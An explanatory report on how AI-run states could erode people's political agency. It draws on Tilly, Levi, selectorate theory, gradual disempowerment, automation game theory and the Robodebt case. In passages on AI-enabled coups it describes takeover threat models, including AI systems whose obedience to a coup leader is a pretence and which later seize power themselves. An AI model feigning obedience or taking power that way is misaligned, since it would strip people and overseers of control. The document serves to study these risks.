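# How human political agency could be removed from states run by machines

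## Why rulers have needed people, and what a machine-run state would change

Political agency is people's practical ability to shape, contest and reverse the decisions of the state that governs them. Every state so far has depended on people to pay and collect taxes, serve in armies, keep records, judge cases and mostly obey the law without constant policing. In a machine-run state, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would do most of the administering, policing, fighting, drafting and advising, whether or not humans still held the formal offices. No such state exists. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over states that moved in this direction, even if nobody intended to take it from them.

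AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction, would staff a machine-run state. A chatbot answers a question about a benefit claim, while an agent could look up the claimant's records, compare them with the rules, write the decision, order the payment and start on the next file. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the use of outside tools and long sequences of action among the properties that set AI apart from earlier technology. These properties also let a system fill a post instead of helping the person who holds it. A government with one working agent can copy it for the price of the computing power, whereas each new official takes years to train.

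### Explicit and implicit influence

People influence states in two ways. The first, explicit influence, uses channels that exist for that purpose, such as voting, petitioning, suing and protesting. For example, if enough voters dislike the government's record, they can elect the opposition and remove the ministers from office, through steps set out in law.

Implicit influence is the influence people have because the state or the economy cannot function without their work and cooperation. A general strike is an example. When drivers, dockers, power-station crews and clerks all stop work at once, shops run out of goods, and the government has to negotiate or find replacements. The strikers get a say over matters such as pensions, even though no statute gives them one, because the country needs them back at work. Kulveit and colleagues class strikes with the explicit means of steering an economy,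 presumably because strikers act on purpose. Strikers do intend to exert influence, but a strike has force only because others depend on their work.

Rulers adjust their plans to how they expect people to react, so most of the time nobody has to strike. A general who doubts that conscripts will fire on a crowd does not give the order, and a finance minister who expects a tax to drive out the country's doctors drops it from the budget. This influence leaves few records, so its size is hard to judge.

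Being necessary is not enough, either. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* reduces the matter to a formula:

$$\text{Power} \iff (\text{Violence} \lor \text{Work}) \land \text{Coordination}$$

Under this formula, a group has a say in the political order if it can fight or withhold vital work, and if its members can also act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were poor, illiterate and scattered. Soviet citizens could read and did all the work, but according to the essay, they were weak because surveillance and censorship stopped them from coordinating. The formula is crude, as its author admits. Priests, for example, have held power without fighting or working.

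The essay's argument also has to explain why rich countries have not become less democratic as employment has moved steadily out of farms and factories into services, where a strike often does little harm. The essay's answer is that the material part of the economy stays vital however few people work in it. Services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, but workers in the other 20 per cent can still paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dockers. The author does not much like this answer because it is hard to falsify, since it predicts no visible change until machines take the last vital jobs. The wider argument about machine-run states has the same difficulty.

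### Why no ruler rules alone

A ruler needs other people to keep the economy going, pay taxes, fight, administer and obey, and the people who supply any of these can withhold it. The sociologist Charles Tilly based his account of the European state on this dependence. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares early rulers to racketeers who charged for protection, often against dangers they had created themselves. No monarch of anything larger than a small city-state could govern by his own armed force alone, or afford enough officials to reach from the court to ordinary subjects. Kings therefore ruled through local magnates, who had wide freedom in their own districts and might side with a rebellion.

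War made rulers more dependent on their people, because armies consumed men, food and money that rulers had to extract from the population. Tilly argues that where ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Resistance achieved more when part of the ruling class joined in. The English Revolution of 1640 changed political institutions far more than any Tudor rebellion had, because the gentry mobilised against Charles I.

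France offers the most direct example of rulers exchanging political rights for military service. Tilly recounts in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* that the revolutionary constitution of autumn 1792 abolished the distinction between "active" citizens, men of some substance who could vote, and "passive" citizens, who could not. The argument was largely that men who were liable to fight for a government should help to elect it. Wage-earners without property gained the vote, though servants and vagabonds did not. Many Frenchmen thought conscription was too much to ask in return. In April 1793 an armed crowd in Seysses, a village near Toulouse, shouted that people should kill the revolution's supporters because conscription exposed citizens to death. Between about 1798 and 1805, almost every *département* south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed at least 30 per cent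 of its conscripts as missing.

In Tilly's general version of the sequence, military expansion provokes resistance, resistance leads to struggle and then to bargaining, and the bargains produce citizenship. On his account, broad citizenship depends on extensive domestic taxation, coalitions between classes and large armies recruited from the country's own population. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, often come up in this debate because a government that can draw its revenue from exports has less need to consult anyone.

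A state's dependence gives bargaining power to people who are in a position to use it, but the history does not show that states enfranchise everyone they need. Tilly wrote that his 1985 essay came with "no evidence worthy of the name"; it was a theoretical sketch drawn from his longer historical work. He did not think every country had to follow the European path, since decolonisation, war settlements and the example of existing democracies can all open other ones. He also observed that Mussolini and Hitler emphasised citizenship. French women did not vote until the 1940s, although the state had relied on their work throughout.

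Tilly's bargains begin with resistance, while the political scientist Margaret Levi has studied why people ordinarily comply. In *Why We Need a New Theory of Government* (2006), she uses the term quasi-voluntary compliance for obedience that people give willingly but with coercion in the background. Tax is the standard case, since most people pay without being forced to but know the state can make them. She argues that such compliance is always conditional because people expect something in return, and they comply less when officials become corrupt or the government stops delivering.

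Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, argues that people feel obliged to obey a government that keeps its promises, follows procedures they regard as fair, and can and will punish free-riders. She calls this contingent consent when the state asks for volunteers, and her best example is Canada in the two world wars. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers, but French-speaking Canadians held back because the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education and because they expected orders in a language that not all of them spoke. They also believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. Levi's statistical evidence is weaker. With Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler, she used the Afrobarometer surveys to link government performance to people's willingness to pay tax, but the surveys did not record whether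 anyone had paid.

A calculation that Tilly takes from the economic historian Frederic Lane shows what compliance is worth to a ruler. A prince spends 50 on holding off foreign enemies and keeping his subjects in line, collects 75 in taxes, and keeps 25. If his subjects turn sullen and his costs rise to 70, he keeps only 5. Willing obedience saves money, so even a selfish prince has a reason to earn it. If a machine police force cut his costs to 30, that reason would weaken, even if the prince were no crueller than before.

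Even a ruler whom the whole population obeys needs close backers. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts from this point. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support a ruler must keep to stay in office. It consists of millions of voters in a large democracy and perhaps a few dozen officers under a junta.

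A ruler who divides a budget *B* among a coalition of *W* people can give each member *B*/*W*. With a budget of one billion and a coalition of a thousand, each member gets a million, which is enough to buy loyalty. With a coalition of ten million, each gets only a hundred, and the ruler does better to spend on roads and schools that everyone uses. The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate, *S*, also matters. In the simplest version of the theory, a backer who defects to a challenger has a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the next coalition. When *W* is small relative to *S*, defecting is therefore risky, and the ruler can keep backers loyal with less money. This explains how a ruler can treat most of the population badly and remain secure, but the ruler still depends on a coalition of people who can leave.

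AI could remove that limit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. They describe AI workforces with singular loyalty, in which the whole staff obeys one person or a small group, whereas human staff would have divided loyalties. In selectorate theory, this means *W* would shrink towards the ruler alone. Their argument assumes AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers.

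### The argument for gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence without a coup or any other sudden seizure of power. In gradual disempowerment, they lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them in many separate roles. Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps that this could happen. They apply the word "alignment", which usually describes whether an AI system does what people want, to economies and governments as well.

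1. Humans influence large systems such as governments and economies, and these systems are fairly well aligned with what humans want, though nothing makes this automatic.
2. Two things maintain the alignment: explicit human actions such as voting, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
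4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If many of them drift far enough together, humans will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to secure their own survival.

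The first two steps are observations about the present, with some judgement mixed in. Not everyone would describe the government they live under as "fairly well aligned". The second step also includes the stronger suggestion that implicit pressures on states may matter more than explicit ones. Work like Tilly's and Levi's makes this plausible, but nobody has been able to test it, because no state has ever run without people.

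Steps four and five each start from an observation and end in a prediction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence public policy and popular attitudes, which shows that power in one system can corrupt another. The claim that AI would strengthen such effects is an extrapolation. Steps three and six are entirely predictions.

Step three should draw most of the disagreement, because it claims that explicit influence would decline along with implicit influence, and it might not. A state that needed nothing from its voters could still count their votes, and losing governments could still leave office. Kulveit and colleagues expect these procedures to survive but decide less. Politicians would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is, and a government that needed little from its citizens would lose little by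 cutting back their rights. Their closest evidence is the rentier state, which is a partial comparison because oil money frees a government from depending on taxpayers but leaves it dependent on human soldiers and police.

Step six covers two conditions. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people lose their say in how the state is run, though they may live with less crime and better public services. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats them as a nuisance or a threat, and they struggle to keep basic freedoms. Accepting step three gives a reader good reason to take the relative form seriously, but the absolute form needs further argument, as does any claim that the loss would last. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not make disempowerment permanent, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the systems, and institutions that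 can revise the arrangement. Only when these are also gone does lock-in begin, meaning that people no longer have any realistic means of changing the political arrangement they live under.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Losing control to AI" can mean that one person rules through machines, that a small group does, or that nobody does. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) offers a way to tell these cases apart. He defines power over people as the ability to affect their prospects, their options, or their beliefs and desires. If an automated system does this while its designers or owners effectively control it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, then on Lazar's account the system itself may hold the power, even if it is not conscious.

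In a state staffed by AI that obeys one ruler, the ruler does not need any minister or general to agree. Davidson and colleagues note that such a ruler could replace even the closest allies who had helped seize power, and would then answer to no one.

A small group with a machine staff might be a junta, a cabinet or the top management of an AI company. People outside the group are in much the same position as under a single ruler. Some politics survives inside the group, at least while the machines act only on joint orders, because the members need one another's agreement. If any one member can command all the machines alone, the group may not last.

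A state that no human steers can still look normal. Ministers and judges keep the formal power that law and institutions grant them, but they lack actual power, which comes from wealth, arms or the ability to disrupt. They sign what the AI systems prepare and can neither foresee nor change the results. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without a plot by any AI system, even while each one follows its instructions correctly.

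The outcomes can also follow one another. The author of *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* expects power to pass to the few humans who command the machines, and then, probably before long, to the machines. Davidson and colleagues allow for something similar, a coup that succeeds only until the AI systems behind it, whose obedience was a pretence, take over themselves. Which outcome is likelier is a separate question, and it depends on how far machines could fill each of the roles through which people now hold influence over the state:

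- officials, who apply the rules and have discretion, the room to decide how, or whether, to apply them
- leaders, legislators and judges, who take the decisions and can reject the advice they get
- soldiers and police, who can refuse an order
- workers, who can stop the economy
- taxpayers, whose money the government needs
- voters, who can dismiss a government even if they have no other hold on it

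## What pushes governments to hand work and decisions to machines

Governments have relied on people partly because nothing else could do the work. AI now lets ministers and officials choose between people and machines for each office. Four pressures push them towards machines: rivalry with other states, the cost and slowness of human administration, rulers' wish for staff who do not resist, and lobbying by suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the first three. Lobbying needs separate treatment because suppliers gain from a sale whether or not the state does.

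### Rivalry between states

Heads of government, defence ministers and generals feel rivalry with other states most. With automation, they can have an army that reacts faster and an economy that can pay for it. In return, they accept systems they understand less well than they understand their own staff, and their citizens lose the leverage that comes from being needed.

A small game shows why leaders might automate even if they would rather not. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in their armies and ministries or to automate. The first number in each cell is how much A's leaders value the outcome, and the second is how much B's leaders value it. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

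| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states do better if neither automates (3 each) than if both do (2 each), because if both automate, neither gains an advantage and both lose human judgement. But if B doesn't automate, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and only 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by automating. The same is true for B, so both automate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A's leaders learned that B's leaders also dislike automation, A would still gain by automating alone.

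The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed a general theory of this kind of pressure in the article *On Technological Determinism* (2015). The theory, which he called "military–economic adaptationism", holds that economic and military competition confines societies and their technologies to certain paths. He accepts that people make choices. Historians who study single inventions find plenty of choice, while those who compare societies over centuries find patterns that nobody seems to have chosen, and Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he cited the old saying that technology merely opens a door and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, is closer to the subject of this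 report, as it deals with competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. (Historians dispute how complete the loss was.) In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would come back with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island.

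Dafoe admits that Tokugawa Japan is an unusually clear case of competition pushing a government to adopt technology. Most governments copy powerful neighbours or prepare for threats long before anyone attacks, so it is hard to tell whether they are responding to competition, fashion or ideology. He also accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. A country with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours has far more room to refuse a technology than Tokugawa Japan had.

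Statistical evidence also supports the view that leaders respond to rivals. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined how quickly states took up new technology over the past two hundred years. States adopted technology faster when power was spread among several countries than when a few dominated, and changes in the spread of power came before changes in the speed of adoption. Government policies to promote adoption were also correlated with worries about foreign competition. However, a country can take up a technology quickly without using it in the civil service.

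Competition can push states towards different internal structures, however. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that competition produces larger, more centralised states where states are densely packed, but larger and looser empires where they are not. It also argues that leaders take as much as they can from their people whether or not they face a foreign threat, which challenges Tilly's view that war drives rulers to extract more. If so, a ruler might automate tax collection even in a peaceful world.

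Several changes to the payoffs would overturn the game's result. One is that accidents and bad decisions reduce an automating state's payoff by *f*. A state that automates alone then gets 4 − *f*, and each gets 2 − *f* if both automate. If *f* is greater than 1, each state does better by keeping people, whatever the other does. But this deters leaders only if they expect these failures and suffer some of the harm themselves.

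A treaty changes the game by penalizing cheating. Suppose a state that automates alone is caught with probability *q* and then receives a penalty *p*. Cheating is worth 4 − *qp* on average, so a state that expects the other to comply will comply too if *qp* is at least 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch at least half of all cheating. Both states would still automate if each expected the other to, so the treaty also requires some trust between them.

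Verification can help even without a penalty if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until it finds the other automating, and from then on automates for good. A cheat gets 4 a year for the *k* years before discovery and 2 a year afterwards, instead of a steady 3. If leaders value next year at 90 per cent of this year, cheating does not pay as long as

$$0.9^{k} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

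which holds for up to six years. The calculation assumes that a lead of a few years does not win the contest outright. If it does, there are no later years in which to punish the cheat.

Inspectors would find AI much harder to verify than most weapons. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine, in contrast to narrow technologies like the aircraft carrier. Aircraft carriers can be counted by satellite, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its computers schedule trains or plan military operations.

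The payoffs in the table also reflect only what leaders value. A ruler who regards citizens' leverage as a nuisance might rate the outcome where both states automate above 3. Two such rulers would face no dilemma and have no reason to sign a treaty.

### Cost and speed

Finance ministries want smaller wage bills, and both agency heads and the public want shorter queues. This pressure to save money and time exists in small and peaceful countries too, and it affects offices that have little to do with national power, such as those that issue parking permits. It is probably also the most popular of the four pressures, because citizens receive part of the gain. It is harder for them to notice that they are losing officials who know the district, can explain a decision and can be argued with.

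Speed would matter more if technology advanced faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can do research could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human thought and institutional timetables stayed about as slow as they are now. Decision-makers would be like people who had lived through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of slow institutions, the paper cites a meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which may have caused part of the delay.

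The paper recommends removing bureaucracy that makes it needlessly hard to use advanced AI in government, which is reasonable where a rule protects nobody. But a notice period gives outsiders time to read the evidence and prepare objections, so an agency that abolished a two-week notice period would save time but weaken a channel of explicit influence. Such savings also lead to others. When a system prepares a file in four minutes and an official takes three days to approve it, the official causes nearly all of the delay, so a manager looking for the next improvement will start with the approval step.

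Refusing to automate also carries risks. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its society and one too weak to govern. Advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor by increasing surveillance and control, or by eroding the state's legitimacy until it can't govern effectively. A ministry that takes eight months to do what a private system does in an afternoon will soon lose the public's respect. So even officials who care about citizens' influence have a good reason to adopt some of the technology.

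### Staff who do not resist

Rulers who fear their own officials and soldiers have a further motive, which is to secure obedience. Human staff can leak, strike, take bribes, build their own followings or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues note that an AI system does none of this if its operators really control it. The kings Tilly describes relied on magnates to help them govern, and machine administrators could have made those magnates unnecessary.

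Autocrats probably feel this pressure most strongly, and there is evidence that they adapt their technology to political threats. According to *AI and Leviathan Part II*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, China's leaders closely studied the internet-enabled revolts in Egypt and Tunisia and then invested more in internet surveillance. This shows that they wanted to prevent public resistance, but not that they wanted to replace officials, and the surveillance system still needed many people to run it.

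Elected leaders have a milder form of the same wish. A minister who has promised to change the benefits system may see the civil service's objections as obstruction, and some voters will agree. According to the same commentary, populist leaders who promise to root out corruption are a symptom of institutions that no longer fit their society. Such a leader could present replacing officials with machines as a reform.

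A ruler who replaces officials with machines loses the information that officials' resistance can provide. A police commander who refuses to clear a square may be telling the ruler that the order would start a riot, and an inspector who is slow to enforce a rule may know that it is unworkable. Fully obedient machines would carry out even a mistaken order. The ruler also comes to depend on the people who maintain and update the machines, who may be few and may work for a private company.

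### Suppliers

Companies that build AI systems want governments as customers, and they approach ministers and procurement officers directly. A government that buys these systems gains abilities it could not build itself, at least not soon, but gives up some control over how its own offices work.

AI suppliers also have an interest in how leaders see the other pressures. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, a commentary in Palladium magazine, describes how the public messages of leading AI companies and their investors changed over about two years. They first stressed benefits to all of humanity, then increasingly presented AI as a zero-sum contest between nations in which the companies needed the support of the national security establishment. The commentary acknowledges that part of the change reflected real progress in AI, so the change does not prove that the companies were exaggerating.

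In the game above, a supplier can give a state reason to automate, without changing any payoff, by persuading a minister that the rival has already done so. The minister then expects to be in the right-hand column, where even a state that would have kept to a treaty does better by automating. Intelligence agencies can check such claims, but they may be buying from the same suppliers.

A government can buy technology without gaining control of it. Andreas Kruck of the University of Munich finds that even the United States, the leading power in military AI, has struggled to control military innovation in private firms and has tried different methods over time. If the United States has trouble, a small country that rents its systems from abroad will have more. According to Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, the Trump administration is trying to expand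 American influence by giving other countries access to American models and, in some cases, hardware.

### Why a step is hard to take back

Governments often reverse bad purchases, but handing work to machines can be harder to undo, partly because staff lose skills. An official who approves a machine's drafts for five years gets less practice at writing them, and may find it harder to notice a bad one. Experienced staff also know many things that are not in the files, such as which employer routinely misreports wages or which form confuses people who are not native speakers of the country's language.

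When a government dismisses its caseworkers, it loses their knowledge entirely. They find other jobs, and after a few years most will not come back. The savings go to other budgets, so a minister who wants to rehire must find new money for something the public thinks it already has.

Dependence on a supplier makes this worse. Over time an agency rewrites its records, forms and procedures to fit one company's system. Negotiators on both sides then know that the agency may no longer be able to run the service during a dispute over price.

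Expecting automation can stop training before any machine has taken over the work, so a mistaken forecast can do some of the same damage as a correct one. If students expect AI to do most legal drafting in ten years, fewer will study it, and universities will close the courses. If an office of 1,000 people stops recruiting because it expects to automate, and loses 5 per cent of its staff each year, after ten years it will have about 600 people, none with less than ten years' service. If the new system then works poorly, the office will need 400 recruits, and the people who should train them will be busy covering for the missing staff.

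A 2026 paper puts numbers on this kind of decline. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, starts from policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select news for attention make crises more prominent, institutions move money and experts to emergencies, and the people who could have questioned a machine's recommendations leave or lose practice. The institution then delegates more. The model measures human capacity, *C*, as an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend:

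$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

Here *D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates, and *u* is 1 in a year when it doesn't use its own capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the loss from delegation, *δ*, at 0.08 a year and the loss from disuse, *α*, at 0.09, drawing on research into outsourcing, privatisation and how skills fade. An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, and half its original capacity in under four years. With these values, the simulations reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With slower decay it takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster decay 8 to 12.

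The model cannot show that the decline is irreversible, because its equation has no term for recovery. Nothing an institution does, such as hiring, training or reform, can raise *C*. Every set of values leads to the same end, which Sahoo presents as a sign of robustness, but an equation in which capacity can only fall or stay level would give that result anyway. Some of the evidence for the decay rates is also doubtful. Sahoo cites an article entitled *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory* for the figure that complex mental skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice.

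The paper's historical test uses the US federal budget. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. He also reports that its share of all federal spending fell from about 86 to about 52 per cent. Together these figures imply that the government spent around $175 billion a year, but it spends trillions. Even with correct figures, the test would be about crises and budgets rather than AI, since AI agents played almost no part in the federal government in those years. Sahoo acknowledges that the study covers only one country, that the decay rates are uncertain and that smooth equations miss sudden changes of regime. The paper's list of things to measure is more useful, and includes how long experts stay in post and how often officials challenge an AI recommendation.

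Countries can recover lost skills, as Japan did when it rebuilt its arms industry within decades of Perry's visit, after two centuries of neglect. Dafoe himself suspects that many claims about early choices locking societies into a technology are overstated. But Japan could send students abroad and buy foreign books because other countries had kept the skills it had lost. If most governments automated the same offices at about the same time, a country that changed its mind would have nobody to learn from.

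### How fast governments will move

The speed of adoption matters because a slow change leaves time to notice mistakes while the old staff are still there. Measurements of AI progress suggest that the change could be quick. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It calls this the time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the horizon of the best public models at about an hour and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would pass 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, a little over four years after the paper, and public models have improved faster than that since.

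Many of a caseworker's files probably take an hour or less. But METR's tasks were largely software tasks with answers that a program could check. A program can check a tax calculation, but not whether a child is safe at home. A 50% success rate is also far too low for a pension office, unless someone or something catches the errors.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a different conclusion about pace in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which means over decades. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy slowly because factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them. Much of government consists of open-ended work that nobody has reorganised for machines. Perry World House offers some support for this view,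 finding that the United States has no clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy despite its strength in AI. Federalism and public beliefs about what the government should be able to do also complicate matters.

Organisations are also slow to automate because people resist. American dockworkers who went on strike in October 2024 won a contract that limits automation in ports, and unions of public employees can seek similar terms. Unions have the most bargaining power before the machines arrive, while the employer still needs their members' work. Courts can also intervene. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that scored people for the risk of benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Such a ruling may only delay a programme, because the legislature can often pass a new law with better safeguards.

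Voters push governments both toward automation and away from it, because they dislike queues as well as unaccountable machines. Public failures have the most direct effect because they raise the cost *f* in the game. Australia abandoned Robodebt, its automated debt-recovery scheme, after demanding money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. For most of the roughly four years it had run, welfare recipients bore the cost while ministers reported savings.

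METR's figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since the figures measure what AI systems can do and the argument concerns how organisations use them. The delay between a system becoming able to do a task and a government handing it over would help show whether capability or organisations set the pace. If governments take as long to hand over a task in 2028 as they did in 2024, organisations are setting the pace. If the delay shrinks each time the systems improve, capability is setting it. Milner and Solstad's history suggests also testing whether ministries speed up when a rival does. Counts of software licences would be a poor measure, because an office can buy a system and hardly use it. Better measures would be the number of staff per thousand decisions, the share of decisions that no person reads, and the number of trainees an agency takes on. A government-wide programme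 like that of the United Arab Emirates could supply such figures early.

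## How officials could be replaced, and what is lost with their discretion

Most dealings between people and the state are small matters such as tax returns, building permits, benefit claims and parking fines. The officials who handle them apply rules that other people wrote, but the rules rarely settle every case. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what each citizen receives or owes. He argued that their routines and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

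Officials' discretion gives them implicit influence. A minister who wants to cut benefits needs thousands of people to do it, and any of them can notice a mistake, bend a rule, refuse an instruction or talk to a journalist. Citizens benefit too, because they have someone to persuade. How much of this influence would survive automation depends on how the office is designed.

### A caseworker handles the claim

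Suppose Ana works in a restaurant for the first half of the year and earns $1,000 a fortnight. She loses the job, claims income support for the second half, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Later the benefits office receives a tax record showing that she earned $13,000 that year, but not when she earned it. Someone has to find out whether she was working while she was claiming income support.

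In an office run by people, this takes perhaps an hour. The caseworker reads the file, sees that the job ended in June, and rings the restaurant to confirm. If the restaurant has closed and Ana has lost her payslips, the caseworker can accept bank statements, even if the manual asks for payslips. If a superior tells the office to demand money from everyone in Ana's position, the caseworker can object, work slowly, refuse, or leak the instruction. Ana can also appeal to another official and then to a tribunal, and each will review the case afresh.

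The same freedom lets officials treat people arbitrarily. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch department for student grants worked before it had computers. Its officials knew many of the students, rang them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. An official with this much freedom can also ask for a bribe, and a claimant who needs the money that week would find it hard to refuse.

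### Software applies fixed rules

The Dutch grants department lost its caseworkers gradually, over about 30 years. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step needed standard inputs from the step before, so managers standardised more and more of the assessment. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law specified the assessment in such detail that clerks only had to type in the forms, and by around 2000 students were entering most of the data themselves. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

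Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a system-level bureaucracy. Its staff design and link the computer systems, manage the process, or answer the public's questions and objections, but they do not decide ordinary cases.

Dutch speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge could ask why the driver had been in a hurry. Parliament then moved most of these offences out of criminal law, and cameras and computers took over. Under the old system, drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing sometimes got their fines reduced, but the new law did not allow this. At first the collection agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notices.

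Fixed rules have advantages. A program's decision does not depend on whether an official noticed that an applicant came by car, and nobody can bribe a program. It also answers in seconds, which matters to someone waiting for rent money. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Albania also appointed an AI "minister" for public procurement in the hope of ending bribery. But a dishonest person can still corrupt a system's input data or its rules, and changing a rule affects far more people than one corrupt clerk could.

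Discretion moves to the system's designers, who decide what a vague term means, which records to link and what to do when information is missing. These choices are political, but a legislator who would argue over a clause in a bill may never see the code. For student grants, designers turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the law. Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed laws. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

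Ana's claim shows what one such choice can do. Suppose the designers decide that when nobody supplies dates, the program should spread a year's earnings evenly. It divides $13,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns her $500 in each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, the program calculates that the office overpaid her during her 13 fortnights on benefit by

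$$13 \times 0.5 \times (500 - 100) = 2{,}600$$

dollars, although she owes nothing. Ana and her benefit rates are invented, but Australia used this method on hundreds of thousands of people.

### Robodebt

Before 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared claimants' declared incomes with tax records. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting each person and, if necessary, making the employer supply details. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the claimant's agreement. The Robodebt scheme removed most of these checks. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme, and the Tasmanian Times reprinted the commission's overview in *Report* (2023).

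The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package that it expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. The department planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years. It sent people an income figure from the tax office and told them to explain any difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the computer averaged the income, raised a debt and added a 10 per cent penalty. People who confirmed the annual figure because it was correct could get a debt the same way. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

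After pilots in 2015, the online system opened fully in September 2016, and the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have expected the computer to average most people's incomes. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, and some of them first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

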